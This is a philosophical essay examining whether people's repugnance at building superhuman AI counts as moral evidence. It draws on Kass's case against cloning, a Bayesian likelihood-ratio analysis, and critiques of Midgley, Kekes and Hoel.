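# Moral repugnance as evidence about creating superhuman artificial minds

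## What it means to treat repugnance as moral evidence

An appeal to repugnance is an ethical argument that treats people's strong revulsion at a practice as a reason to think the practice wrong. The best-known example is Leon Kass's *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1998), an essay against human cloning whose first version appeared in 1997, soon after the news of Dolly the cloned sheep. Some people now make the same kind of appeal against artificial intelligence. If many people are repelled to hear that companies mean to build minds greater than their own, is their revulsion a reason to think that building such minds would be wrong?

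Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, is AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance across nearly all intellectual tasks. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gave a similar description to the 2,000 American adults it surveyed. Its examples included scientific discoveries far beyond the reach of human researchers, plans that outmanoeuvre human organizations, and systems that design better AI systems. A chess program that beats every human player doesn't qualify, because it excels at only one task. The definition covers only performance and leaves open whether the system feels anything, so of two people who recoil from "creating a mind", one may be picturing a being with an inner life and the other a very powerful tool. Official American usage has lately become much looser. In October 2026 President Trump ordered the US government to call AI in general "Super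 Intelligence", according to Novaknown's *Trump Made Big Tech's 'Super Intelligence' Pitch Official* (2026).

Superhuman AI in the strict sense does not exist yet, but AI already does some things that no human had managed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. Alpöge had found the proof of this problem, the most famous open one in mathematics, working with the company's model Claude. Specialists certified the proof as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Lean community blog, 2026).

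Some companies say they intend to go further. Mark Zuckerberg's essay *The Future is for Everyone* promises that people will be using superintelligence "beyond human capacity" within a few years, and describes what his company, Meta, is building to make that happen. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but with limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people.

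### Four reactions that go by one name

People who say that the prospect of superhuman artificial minds repels them may be reporting any of several states, and an argument that works for one state may fail for another.

Disgust, strictly speaking, is the emotion of revulsion that evolved around spoiled food, disease and contamination. *Review of the gastric physiology of disgust* describes it as, at its core, the brain and body working closely together to avoid contaminants, and quotes an early account that tied it primarily to taste. Someone who touches a robot with warm, moist, lifelike skin and then wants to wash their hands has felt this kind of disgust. A data centre is much less likely to provoke it. But *Evaluating the Presence of Disgust in Animals* notes that researchers also count "socio-moral" triggers such as cheating and deception, which have no obvious link to disease. So a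 person who calls AI disgusting may mean something that has little to do with nausea.

Unease is broader than repugnance. It covers any negative feeling about a prospect, including worry and fear, and implies neither disgust nor a moral judgement. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a "speed limit" on AI development and delayed training of the company's next model by at least six weeks. A reader who finds that news frightening is uneasy, but need not think that anyone has done wrong.

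A moral intuition is an immediate sense that something is right or wrong, reached without conscious argument. For example, someone who hears for the first time of a plan to build a mind greater than any human one might think at once that nobody should do it, without having a reason to offer. Such a thought can come without strong emotion. Repugnance is a moral intuition felt as a strong recoil. It differs from unease because it includes a sense that the thing is wrong, and it need not involve nausea.

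A settled moral conviction is a judgement that a person holds firmly and keeps when the facts change. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports that most people asked about four applications of AI (art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions) did not object to them. Most of those who did object said they would continue to do so even if AI proved beneficial. The researchers call this consequence insensitivity, which means saying one would still oppose a thing however much good and however little harm it did. In a passage that appears in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), they regard it as the hallmark of moral conviction, as opposed to practical calculation. A person who would oppose AI romantic companions just as much if they made lonely people happier has a conviction of this sort. People can already use these applications, so the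 finding does not carry over directly to machines that nobody has built.

People can think a technology wrong without finding it disgusting. In *Emotional Reactions to Human Reproductive Cloning* (2016), the philosopher May surveyed 226 Americans who had read a short explanation of cloning. About 47% judged it immoral. Only 11.5% used a word like "disgust" when asked what emotions came to mind, and 31% picked "disgust or repugnance" from a list. Anxiety was more common, at 45%. Even among those who condemned cloning, about four in ten did not pick "disgust or repugnance" from the list. The sample was small and came from an online work platform, so the exact percentages are not very reliable, but the gap between condemning cloning and being disgusted by it is wide enough to hold despite these limitations.

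May also points out that people sometimes say "repugnant" merely to signal disapproval. If the word means no more than "wrong", then arguing that superhuman AI is wrong because it is repugnant is circular. The feeling of repugnance can support a moral judgment only if it is distinct from that judgment.

One could argue from intuition alone, without the emotion. May accepts that intuitive disapproval of cloning is arguably widespread, but notes that appealing to it is a different argument, roughly "It seems wrong, so it probably is". Anyone who argues this way can no longer cite a particular emotion as a special source of insight, and must explain where the intuition comes from and how reliable it is.

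### Dangerous, or wrong in itself

People object to superhuman AI on two grounds. One is that it is dangerous, which is a claim about what would probably happen. The other is that creating it is wrong in itself, even if it were safe and had good consequences. Someone might think, for instance, that making such a mind oversteps the human place in the world, or turns a mind into a product.

Some objections to building a superhuman mind depend on the danger and others do not, but both kinds can be moral. Drunk driving is wrong because it is dangerous, and it would not be wrong if it were safe. Many would argue that building a machine that might kill everyone is wrong for the same reason. To find out which kind of objection someone has, one can ask whether they would still object if the machine were safe and did a great deal of good.

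OpenAI's position shows how easily an objection based on danger can be mistaken for one based on principle. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote in a November 2026 post that the company "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. Out of context, that could pass for a principled refusal, but the same post proposes limits that loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, so most of the objection would disappear if the danger did.

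Surveys can also blur the line. Bryson Gillette asked respondents to rate six risks as reasons not to develop superhuman AI: AI that becomes impossible to control, human extinction, concentrated power, the replacement of human decision-making, systems that improve beyond human intervention, and a transformation of human society and values. Only the last seems like something a person might reject even if it went well. The list omitted the view that creating such a mind is wrong whatever the outcome, so respondents who held that view had to express it through one of the risks.

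Some objections fall into both categories. One person dreads the loss of human control because of what an uncontrolled machine would do, while another, who may sign the same petition, thinks that humans ought to govern themselves even if a machine would govern them better.

Repugnance matters mainly for the claim that creating superhuman AI is wrong in itself. People who want to know whether a system is dangerous can test it, study its failures and argue over forecasts, and public repugnance adds little to these methods. But no test can show whether it was wrong to make the system, so we have to rely largely on our moral sense of particular cases. Ethical intuitionists openly accept this approach. In a 2009 reply to Kass on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan starts from the view that moral theories should begin with simple, concrete cases. Kass makes a related point about incest. He says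 we are suspicious of anyone who explains its enormity by the genetic risks of inbreeding alone, since our horror seems to concern something other than the risk.

### The likelihood ratio

Moral evidence is a fact that should change how probable we think a moral claim is. Kass gives widespread revulsion a stronger role than this. He calls it "prima facie evidence of foulness and violation" and puts the entire burden of argument on those who would dismiss it, so it prevails until somebody rebuts it. Under the weaker, probabilistic standard, repugnance can be evidence and still be outweighed by other considerations.

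How much it counts for depends on the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the reaction is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of new information, then gives:

odds after = odds before × P(reaction if wrong) / P(reaction if not wrong)

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a claim that is as likely to be true as false has odds of 1. "Odds before" are the odds a person gives a claim, such as the claim that creating superhuman AI is wrong in itself, before learning how people react to the idea. P stands for probability, and the fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, while a ratio of exactly 1 means that learning about the reaction should leave them unchanged.

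It is easy to overlook the bottom of the fraction, the probability that people would recoil even if creating such minds were not wrong. They might recoil from anything so large and strange. If so, the bottom of the fraction is as big as the top, and the recoil is worthless as evidence. Similarly, if a dog barks as readily at the postman as at burglars, its owner learns nothing from the barking, however loud it gets. Kass sees this difficulty, which is why he insists that our revulsion at cloning does not come from its strangeness or novelty. He is in effect claiming that the bottom number is small.

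The formula also implies that if repugnance makes wrongness more probable, its absence makes wrongness less probable. Anyone who cites public horror at superhuman AI as evidence that creating it is wrong must therefore accept any future public indifference as evidence against that conclusion, unless they can trace the indifference to a cause unrelated to right and wrong. Kass offers such a cause for cloning: he thinks films, cartoons and jokes have made people less resistant to it. He may be right, but a critic can likewise attribute the original horror to films.

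Widespread repugnance is stronger evidence when people arrived at it separately. If ten thousand people recoil from the idea of superhuman artificial minds because they all grew up on the same stories about murderous robots, their reactions carry little more information than a handful would.

The two probabilities are harder to estimate. We cannot compare how often people feel repugnance in worlds where creating superhuman minds is wrong and in worlds where it is not. The estimates have to rest on indirect evidence, chiefly the record of past repugnance toward practices that we now feel able to judge, and whatever psychologists can discover about the causes of today's repugnance. People who disagree about that record will put different numbers into the formula, but they can at least use it to see where they disagree.

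The ratio also depends on the specific reaction and claim. Someone who recoils from superhuman AI because they picture it killing everyone would recoil just as hard if making it were dangerous but otherwise innocent. Their fear may be slight evidence of danger, but for the claim that the act is wrong in itself, the ratio is close to 1. A person with a settled conviction may have argued their way to it, and anyone who weighs those arguments and then adds the conviction has counted the same evidence twice. The most useful reaction would be a recoil that nobody argued the person into and that persists when they suppose the machine is safe and its effects are good. Such reactions are hard to collect because people who agree to suppose that a superhuman machine is safe may still not believe it.

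Most of the dispute over repugnance is about the size of this ratio. Kass and his allies treat repugnance as knowledge, a grasp of real wrongs that reason can only partly put into words. Sceptics treat it as an error caused by prejudice or attachment to the status quo, and think it would be just as likely to arise where nothing was wrong. Others take a position in between and treat it as evidence to be tested. They judge how much weight a particular reaction deserves only after examining where it came from and how often similar reactions have been right.

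## The case that repugnance can be moral knowledge

When Kass published his essay in *The New Republic* in June 1997, American politicians were still deciding how to respond to the cloning of Dolly the sheep. Ian Wilmut and his colleagues had transferred 277 nuclei from adult sheep cells into emptied eggs, which produced one live lamb. Polls showed overwhelming opposition to cloning people. President Clinton had stopped federal funding for human cloning research and given a national bioethics commission ninety days to report. Congress had several bills to consider and was waiting for the report.

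Kass, who had trained as a physician and biochemist and had been writing against human cloning for thirty years, did not trust the commission. He complained that experts saw new reproductive techniques only as neutral tools, good or bad according to their users' motives, as new options for people exercising their reproductive rights, or as ways to produce healthier and more gifted children. Someone who thinks this way asks whether everyone consented, whether anyone got hurt and how the children turned out. If the answers are satisfactory, they see nothing left to object to and dismiss any lingering worry as symbolic. Kass thought this worry was about what was really wrong with cloning.

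Leon Kass starts from the words used to describe human cloning: offensive, grotesque, revolting. People recoil from mass-produced look-alikes, from a woman giving birth to a copy of herself or of her dead father, from parents who order a replacement for a child who died, and from embryos kept frozen as a store of spare tissue. He grants that "Revulsion is not an argument", and that people now calmly accept some things that used to repel them, though not always for the better. But in "crucial cases", he argues, repugnance expresses a deep wisdom "beyond reason's power fully to articulate it". His examples are father-daughter incest (even with consent), sex with animals, mutilating a corpse, eating human flesh, rape and murder. He doubts that anyone can give an argument fully adequate to the horror of these things, and he thinks that failing to give one plainly does not make the revulsion suspect.

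### The argument step by step

Kass, who partly blames analytic philosophy for the decline of bioethics, doesn't number his premises. With numbered premises, his argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Incest, bestiality, the mutilation of corpses, cannibalism, rape and murder are gravely wrong, and people who feel repugnance at them are perceiving that wrongness.
2. Nobody can give an argument fully adequate to the horror of these acts.
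3. A person's inability to give such an argument does not make their repugnance suspect.
4. So repugnance is sometimes moral knowledge that reason cannot fully put into words.
5. The repugnance that people feel at human cloning is of this kind.
6. So people who feel repugnance at human cloning know that it is wrong, even if they cannot fully explain why.

Kass's conclusion about cloning depends on premise 5. Premise 4 is only that repugnance is sometimes wise, and Kass has already granted that people have got over some of their repugnances. A reader therefore needs to know whether the reaction to cloning resembles the horror of murder or one of the repugnances that faded. Kass answers in a single sentence that it "belongs in this category", alongside the horror of incest and murder. He then adds that people recoil from cloning because they sense, immediately and without argument, a violation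 of things they "rightfully hold dear". But the reader still needs to know whether cloning violates anything that people are right to hold dear, and Kass gives his reasons for thinking so only later in the essay.

Only premise 5 mentions cloning, so anyone who wants to use the argument against a different technology can keep the first four premises but must replace the fifth.

Kass (2001) put the step more cautiously four years later in *The Ethics of Cloning*, his testimony to a House of Representatives subcommittee. He wrote that repugnance expresses wisdom in "some crucial cases", and only "suggested" that cloning is one of them. He also described the 1997 essay as an attempt to articulate the moral grounds of our repugnance, which makes the grounds sound more important than the feeling.

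One remark in Kass's testimony is awkward for premise 5. He says that most people share his conclusion, but that some do so for quite different reasons, such as unequal access to the technology, the waste of embryos, or religious objections to playing God. He tells his readers to "never mind why". That is sensible advice for passing a law but bad advice for anyone who treats widespread repugnance as a shared perception, because if people's repugnance varies as much as their reasons do, they have not all perceived the same wrong.

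Kass presumes that widespread horror is right until somebody rebuts it. This reaches the conclusion more directly because it avoids sorting repugnances into wise and unwise, but the same rule would once have protected every widespread repugnance that people have since abandoned. It is also unclear what would count as a rebuttal. If a defender of cloning answered every stated objection, Kass could still reply that the wisdom of repugnance exceeds what anyone can state. McConnell and Kennett (2016), in *Reasons, Reflection, and Repugnance*, read him more charitably. They say he would have no reason to ask his opponents for an argument if he thought his experience of repugnance was final.

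### What the repugnance protects

Kass spends many pages on reasons and a few paragraphs on repugnance itself. He says repugnance "need not stand naked before the bar of reason" and thinks he can put part of its wisdom into words.

Kass's most distinctive reason contrasts begetting with making. A couple who conceive a child give life, through what they are, to someone formed as they were, whereas people who clone give life through what they intend and design, since they choose the child's entire genetic blueprint. Kass argues that a maker stands above the thing he makes, so a cloned child would not be on the same level as the people who produced him. He objects to this inequality between designer and designed, which he thinks is dehumanizing "no matter how good the product", and he insisted in 2001 that he was not objecting to technique as such or claiming that nature knows best. On this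 view, cloning is wrong in itself. Whether the objection succeeds depends on whether design makes a child unequal. A clone could grow up with the same rights as anyone else and ignore his parents' plans, and Kass has to say that something would still be wrong in their relationship.

He also fears for the child's individuality, because a clone would have a genotype that "has already lived" and people would always compare him with the original. Defenders of cloning reply that genes do not make the person, so a clone of Mel Gibson would not be Mel Gibson. Kass cleverly answers that the same defenders insist nobody should be cloned without consent. If Gibson's genotype has nothing to do with who he is, what would he have to complain about, given that researchers already use people's discarded tissue without giving them any benefit from it? This is a problem for anyone who says that genes are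 irrelevant to identity. But it doesn't show that a clone would lack an identity of his own, since Gibson might object to an unauthorized copy for the same reason he would object to a stranger using his face to sell cars.

Kass also says that ordinary parents admit the limits of their control by accepting whatever child arrives. Parents who cloned would expect things of their child rather than only hope for them, because they would have picked its genotype for what the original person had achieved. He calls this despotism, even when it is mild and benevolent.

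Some of Kass's objections would weaken if the technology improved. He pointed out in 2001 that fewer than two or three per cent of attempts to clone animals succeeded, and that many of the animals born alive had serious defects. He concluded that trying to clone a human would be an unethical experiment on the resulting child. If cloning became as safe as ordinary conception, most of that objection would no longer apply, leaving only his point that nobody can presume a future child's consent to being a clone.

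### Evidence or alarm

If these reasons are good, it's unclear what the repugnance adds to them. It might be an alarm that prompts people to look for something wrong and has no further use once they have looked. Or it might be evidence in its own right, which still counts after people have weighed all the reasons.

McConnell and Kennett find Kass ambiguous on this point. He may think we discover what to hold dear by noticing what repels us, or that we already know what we hold dear and repugnance warns us of threats to it. He seems to treat repugnance as a source of knowledge when he says it expresses wisdom beyond reason, but he seems to have already decided what counts as pollution when he says horror is the only fitting response to "pollution and perversion". Giubilini (2016), in *What in the World Is Moral Disgust?*, finds a similar ambiguity in much of the philosophical writing on the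 subject and warns that it can make an argument circular. If cloning disgusts people because they already judge it wrong, their disgust is not evidence that the judgement is correct.

According to its abstract, *Moral Disgust* argues that disgust often comes before any explanation, and that it either draws our attention to a wrong or makes us aware of a kind of wrongness that established moral theory cannot account for. The essay adds that we can always, in principle, explain what disgusts us. Kass disagrees, since he thinks our horror at cloning may have reasons "that reason cannot entirely know".

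An alarm is also evidence, at least to people who have not yet looked for its cause. A woman who hears her smoke alarm from the garden has good reason to think something is burning. Once she has gone inside and found burnt toast, she learns nothing more from the noise. But if one room is locked, the alarm remains evidence about that room, however carefully she searches the others. Similarly, if Kass is right that we can articulate only part of what is wrong with cloning, repugnance remains some evidence about the rest, even after he has given all his reasons. The strength of that evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, and so on how often people feel repugnance at things that are not wrong.

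Kass therefore needs some way to tell wise repugnance from unwise, and McConnell and Kennett say that he does not supply one. They also note that he never says what he means by wisdom, though the word is in his title. They quote a later passage in which he accepts that surgeons must overcome a repugnance at cutting into a whole body, and may do so only to defend the body against worse threats to its integrity. That passage suggests a rule that we may override a repugnance for the sake of what it protects. The rule is decent, but to apply it we must first work out what a given repugnance protects and whether the proposed exception serves it. An infertile couple might say that cloning would serve the family, and Kass would have to answer them with an argument about families, because the feeling alone can't settle whether they are right.

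McConnell and Kennett conclude that repugnance at a new technology may be a reason to proceed with caution, but does not justify ending the debate.

### Midgley and the thoughts inside feelings

The British philosopher Mary Midgley defended repugnance without claiming that any of its wisdom lies beyond reason. In *Biotechnology and Monstrosity* (2000), she argued that the gut sense of repugnance, or "yuk factor", sometimes rests on legitimate objections. Given time, people can spell these out, weigh them, and endorse or dismiss them. She thought they should not rule the emotion out at the start as "mere feeling".

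Midgley thought that people on both sides of these debates have thoughts and feelings, even if those who recoil from a new technology have not yet found words for their thoughts. She therefore rejected the view that supporters rely on reason and opponents on emotion. After their first "yuk", she found, opponents of biotechnology went on to make an intelligible complaint that its promoters were asking everyone to regard species as unreal and nature as infinitely malleable. Even if the complaint is mistaken, it needs an answer. She also accepted that feelings mislead people, and that disgust can come from a chance association, unfamiliarity, or a purely physical revulsion such as a horror of cats.

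Her best example is cruelty. In the sixteenth century Montaigne and a few others expressed disgust at judicial torture and the abuse of animals, which most people around them took for granted. The strength of their feeling made others listen, and during the Enlightenment a humane movement turned it into arguments and political demands. Their repugnance seems to have been right before the theory behind it had been worked out. But we choose this example because we now agree with Montaigne, so it shows that repugnance can lead to moral knowledge, but not how often it does. The case also differs from cloning, because Montaigne could point to the person on the rack, whereas an opponent of cloning has to explain what a healthy cloned child has suffered.

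Midgley also questioned the sharp division between objecting to an act's consequences and objecting to the act in itself. She argued that some bad consequences follow from the nature of the act. People who set up a system of slavery should expect resentment and corruption, because slavery treats people in ways that produce them. She saw the same idea in the public reaction to "mad cow disease" in Britain. To save money, producers had put sheep's brains and other animal waste into cattle feed. The disease spread among the cattle and then to people who ate the beef, and many Britons felt that the industry had brought this on itself by paying so little attention to what cows are.

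The point about slavery is convincing, but the one about cattle is weaker. If the sheep disease had not infected cows, the feed would have insulted the animals just as much, and there would have been no epidemic. Still, if she is right about some cases, a person who recoils from an act may be making a vague but reasonable forecast as well as a moral judgement.

Putting a feeling into words also makes it easier to refute. In *Are chimeras 'natural'?*, Gonzalez-Arnal replies to Midgley that chimeras (organisms that combine cells or genes from different species) are not unnatural according to current evolutionary theory, and that the "yuk" they provoke should not count when we evaluate the technology. The strength of this reply depends on the thought behind the feeling. A biologist can correct people who recoil because they believe that nature keeps species strictly apart, but no fact about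 evolution will settle the matter for people who recoil because they think scientists are treating animals as raw material.

### Kekes and moral disgust

Kekes (1992), a conservative ally, held in *Disgust and Moral Taboos* that disgust has considerable moral significance, drawing on the old idea that people who violate their society's moral taboos are polluted. He gave a fuller account in a 1998 book, which Bollard examines in detail in *Is There Such a Thing as Genuinely Moral Disgust?* For Kekes, disgust is a reasonable response to an act that does someone grievous and unjustified harm in a manner that outrages morally committed witnesses. On this account, a killer who cuts off his victim's limbs inch by inch with a chainsaw does something morally disgusting, while a robber who shoots people for their money does something wrong but not morally disgusting. Kekes thinks that the deepest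 reactions of this sort are not a matter of taste, and that anyone who witnessed such acts would share them.

Bollard objects that all of Kekes's disgusting examples involve large quantities of blood, entrails or excrement, which would turn people's stomachs anyway. If the outrageous manner means exceptional cruelty, then torturing prisoners by depriving them of food and sleep ought to count, but Kekes says it does not. So his examples may show only that people feel ordinary bodily disgust at acts that also happen to be wrong.

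The philosopher Victor Kumar avoids this problem by choosing wrongs that involve no gore: cheating, dishonesty and exploitation. Some of his evidence, as Bollard describes it, comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Players who receive insultingly low offers tend to make a disgusted face. Kumar argues that disgust is a fitting response because this kind of conduct is contagious. In games where everyone pays into a shared pot, when a few players hold back, others soon join them, so it makes sense to shun people who hold back. Bollard doubts that the reaction to low offers is real disgust, and suggests that players who stop paying into the pot may simply want to save what they can of their own money.

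Her doubt about the label matters less for repugnance, which is broader than disgust. Kumar's proposal is valuable because it explains how the feeling might carry information, by detecting a spreading loss of trust. Kass needs a similar explanation for cloning, but he can't use Kekes's or Kumar's. Kekes requires grievous harm, which a healthy clone with loving parents has not obviously suffered, and Kumar requires a breach of trust.

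### Murder, rape and incest

The claim that repugnance is sometimes wiser than reason (premise 4) rests on Kass's list of horrors, but murder and rape are strange examples to include, because we can easily say what is wrong with them. A murderer takes away, against the victim's will, all the life the victim would have had. A rapist overrides someone's control of their own body and often leaves them injured and terrified.

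Kass almost certainly knew this. He claims that no argument is *fully adequate to the horror*, and "adequate" has two possible meanings here. If an adequate argument is one that justifies the judgement that the act is gravely wrong, then premise 2 is false, because we have such arguments about murder and rape. If it is one that conveys as much horror as the act deserves, then premise 2 is true, because no argument does that. But premise 2 then gives no support to the idea of wisdom beyond reason, just as a medical textbook's failure to convey the pain of a kidney stone doesn't show that medicine can't explain the pain.

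Bestiality, cannibalism and the mutilation of corpses are less straightforward, but we can readily state reasons against them too. Animals cannot consent and may suffer. The dead had wishes, and they often have relatives who would be distressed. A medical student who dissects a donated body cuts it up at least as thoroughly as a vandal would, yet we are grateful to the donor. This suggests that we condemn the vandal for showing contempt for the dead person.

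Consensual incest is the hardest case. With a father and daughter, we can doubt the consent because he has had authority over her all her life. But suppose the pair are an adult brother and sister who use contraception, tell nobody and have no regrets. McConnell and Kennett describe experiments by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and a colleague in which people kept insisting that harmless taboo-breaking of this kind was wrong, even after admitting that they could not explain why.

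Kass would probably answer that the brother and sister have damaged something even if neither is sorry, because they can no longer be simply brother and sister to each other. The incest taboo, he says, keeps clear who is related to whom and prevents people from confusing a parent or sibling with a lover or spouse. His account of kinship also supplies what premise 5 lacked, a feature that cloning shares with one of the listed horrors. A woman who clones herself becomes the mother of her own twin. Kass calls being parent to one's sibling the "dreaded result of incest", and cloning would bring it about on purpose.

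This is Kass's strongest support for placing cloning among the crucial cases, but it undermines his use of incest as an example. If confusion of kinship explains what is wrong with incest, then reason can articulate the wrong. Kass could reasonably reply that the explanation is only partial. Adoption, stepfamilies and sperm donation also complicate who is whose parent, yet few people react to them as they react to incest, so something more must explain the strength of the horror. (Kass himself accepts adoption because it helps children who already exist, and calls donor conception "not altogether unproblematic".)

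But this repugnance need not be wisdom. A rule against sex within families protects children best if nobody considers exceptions. People raised with such a rule would feel its force even in the rare case where it protected no one, so they would recoil from the brother and sister whether or not the pair were doing anything wrong. The incest example therefore supports the premise that a person can be right to recoil from something before anyone has worked out why, which is more modest than the premise Kass wanted.

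## The same case made against superhuman minds

Kass's argument needs a new fifth premise to work against superhuman AI, which is that people who recoil from the making of such minds are perceiving a real wrong. The neuroscientist and novelist Erik Hoel made roughly this argument in a June 2021 essay called "We need a Butlerian Jihad against AI". The title refers to the crusade against thinking machines in the backstory of Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. Hoel proposed in the subtitle to ban AI research "by treating it like human-animal hybrids".

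If a laboratory announced that it was growing a creature half human and half chimpanzee, most people would object before asking for a risk assessment, and a promise that the creature would never hurt anyone would do little to reassure them. Hoel wanted the same response to "strong" AI, meaning AI whose abilities are not confined to one kind of task. Commenters on the essay in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, quoted him as calling such AI "immoral in and of itself" and "an abomination". He also proposed a rule, which the science fiction writer Jetse de Vries quotes and attacks in *A Proposal to ban AI research as "A Sound of Thunder"*. Under this rule, a company that sets out to make an AI would have to show that the system fails certain general tests, that it is specialised "in some fundamental way", and that it is "absolutely not conscious in the way humans are".

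One reader attributed Hoel's scruples to "crypto-christianity". Paul Kingsnorth, an English novelist and former radical environmentalist, is openly Christian, having converted to the Orthodox Church. In *Against the Machine* (2025), he describes five centuries of science, capitalism and technology as the growth of a single force, the Machine, now reaching its most complete form in AI. Aaron Labaree's *What Moloch Wants*, in the Cleveland Review of Books, quotes him as writing that "AI" can sound like "just another way of saying 'Antichrist'", and as asking an interviewer, "Are we creating these things or are we summoning them?" In *Is artificial superintelligence the Antichrist?*, another interviewer, Sayers (2025), suggested that much of his writing starts with a feeling of loss and alienation, and Kingsnorth agreed.

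Kass's most direct heirs are more cautious. In February 2026 the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, announced a Council on AI Ethics. Its leader, M. Anthony Mills, had earlier called for a presidential council on AI modelled on the bioethics council that Kass first led. In the new council's founding document, *Offloading Ourselves* (2026), Boyd cites Kass on repugnance and calls the gut reactions of ordinary citizens "worthy starting points for ethical reflection", but adds that they "may provoke more than they prove". Kass claimed much more for repugnance. The council asks people to stop and work out what is bothering them, which is closer to Midgley's position than to his.

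Boyd's case of Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind seventy-year-old prisoner in Louisiana, shows how this is meant to work. Alexander was preparing for a parole hearing when officials told him that a risk-scoring algorithm had made him ineligible. Boyd asks whether readers are troubled because the decision was wrong, because nothing a prisoner does after his crime counts any more, or because no person made the decision. A reader who settles on one of these has a reason they can argue for without mentioning the feeling. As Boyd points out, the algorithm was very simple, so a reader who recoils from it cannot be recoiling from a superior mind.

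### Four things people may be recoiling from

People who say that superhuman AI repels them may be reacting to the creation of any artificial mind, of one made to serve us, or of one superior to ours, or to the blurring of the line between humans and machines. A superhuman AI could provoke some of these reactions and not others.

Hoel's complaint that strong AI would be "not an evolved being" is an objection to making a mind at all. A reader answered that evolution consists of time, matter and chance, none of which has any moral qualities, so it is hard to see why evolving would make a mind better. In a reply that appears to be his, Hoel gave a more useful reason, which was that a conscious AI would be extremely unlikely to have the mind of "a warm fuzzy mammal capable of love". That is plausible, because mammals evolved affection while raising helpless young, and no AI has had to do that.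 But this objection rests on a prediction about what the mind would be like, so it would no longer apply if engineers managed to build an affectionate one.

Hoel objects just as strongly to a machine with no inner life. In *How to Prevent the Coming Inhuman Future*, he relies on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese holds a written conversation in Chinese by following rules in books. His answers make sense to the people outside, but he doesn't understand them. Hoel infers that an AI could be extremely intelligent without being conscious, and he calls such AIs abominations because they "extinguish the light of consciousness". But a machine without experiences doesn't extinguish anyone's consciousness merely by existing, any more than a pocket calculator does. Consciousness would be lost only if such machines replaced conscious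 beings, and the wrong would then be replacing those beings.

Hoel would call AI an abomination whether or not it were conscious, but for different reasons. Both objections could be sound. Still, when someone's reasons change completely and the verdict stays the same, it is natural to suspect that the verdict came first. This would not trouble Kass, who thinks repugnance comes before the reasons for it. But the reasons would then be partly a product of the repugnance, and nobody should count them as independent support for it.

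In the 2021 essay, Hoel also objected to making minds that serve, asking what anyone would do with strong AI "besides effectively have robotic slaves". Epoché Magazine (2024) published a fuller argument, based on Kant's principle that nobody may use a person merely as a means. According to this argument, an artificial being with self-awareness, rationality, autonomy and moral agency is a person and has an absolute right not to be used that way. Creating one only to serve our ends would violate that right, so we should not do it.

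If an AI is a person, the slavery objection to making it a servant seems to me to hold even if engineers design it to want to do its work. A defender of artificial servants can reply that slavery means forcing someone to work against their will, and that hardly anyone is horrified when people breed sheepdogs that love herding. But a sheepdog isn't a person, and if a plantation owner had found a way to breed contented slaves, most of us would think he had found a new way of wronging them.

 

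This objection depends on the AI having an inner life, not on its being superhuman. It would apply to an artificial person of very modest abilities but not to a superhuman system with no inner life. Hoel himself says in the later essay that we would owe an unconscious AI no moral consideration, in which case it could not be a slave.

Repugnance at making a superior, by contrast, makes sense only if the AI is superhuman. People generally don't mind being surpassed. Parents hope their children will be cleverer than they are, and a chess program that beats every grandmaster upsets almost nobody. But a superhuman AI would surpass everyone, including all the children not yet born, at nearly everything. One of Hoel's readers imagined a grandfather who can no longer drive, but whose grandchildren take him wherever he wants, whenever he wants, and thought he would still be happier driving himself.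 Nobody in this story is cruel or careless, so whatever is sad about it would remain even if a superhuman AI were guaranteed to be safe.

Another reader wrote that AI would be a "final departure from the human into an abominable world" whether or not anyone succeeded in aligning it, meaning making it pursue the aims its makers intend. Hoel seems to have replied that he felt almost exactly the same way. In his later essay, he tries to describe what would be lost, and proposes a "Shakespeare Test", which a future civilisation passes if its people can still appreciate Shakespeare and still resemble the people in the plays. A civilisation that fails is a horror to him, like a baby that has turned overnight into an indescribable creature in its crib.

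Hoel also argues that we cannot apply our ethics to inhuman societies, just as we cannot apply it to lions. If so, we have no more right to call such a society immoral than to call it good, and he does not resolve this difficulty. He could argue instead that the wrong lies in the transition to such a society, which humans would carry out while human ethics still applied to them. That is a better argument, but he would have to show that we owe it to someone to remain as we are.

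People repelled by servitude and people repelled by superiority can agree that nobody should build a superhuman AI, but they would also disagree about what to do if somebody did. If the AI were a person, the natural remedy for its servitude would be to free it, and a free superior is what the second group dreads.

The council's main concern is the blurring of the line between humans and machines. Boyd describes a pastor who preaches a sermon written by AI, companies that sell conversations with simulated dead relatives, and a busy mother who clones her voice so that the clone can read to her children at bedtime. He thinks the new problem with AI companions is that people relate "to objects as others". He also opposes "the merge" between man and machine, which OpenAI's Sam Altman has written about enthusiastically and co-founded a company to bring about. None of the chatbot cases requires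 a superhuman mind. A superhuman system that worked only on physics and never posed as anyone's friend might blur the line less than a mediocre chatbot with a human name.

Hoel's comparison of superhuman minds with hybrids has a problem. A creature half human and half chimpanzee would blur the line between species, and scientists would have made it, perhaps for their own purposes, but it would not be superior to anybody. Our horror at such a creature therefore cannot show whether it is wrong to make something greater than ourselves.

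### How far the comparison with cloning holds

Kass's contrast between begetting and making carries over fairly well. For most of history, people could bring a reasoning, talking mind into the world only by having a child, and they didn't choose who that child would be. AI companies decide much of what their models are like. Boyd quotes an OpenAI engineer who concedes that how "alive" a model feels to users is largely within the company's influence.

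Kass's fear of inequality between maker and made applies less well to superhuman AI. Such an AI would be above its makers in ability but below them in status for as long as they controlled it, a combination Kass did not have to consider. A cloned child might also reasonably wish that he had come into the world as other children do, but an AI has no ordinary way of coming into the world that it could wish for instead.

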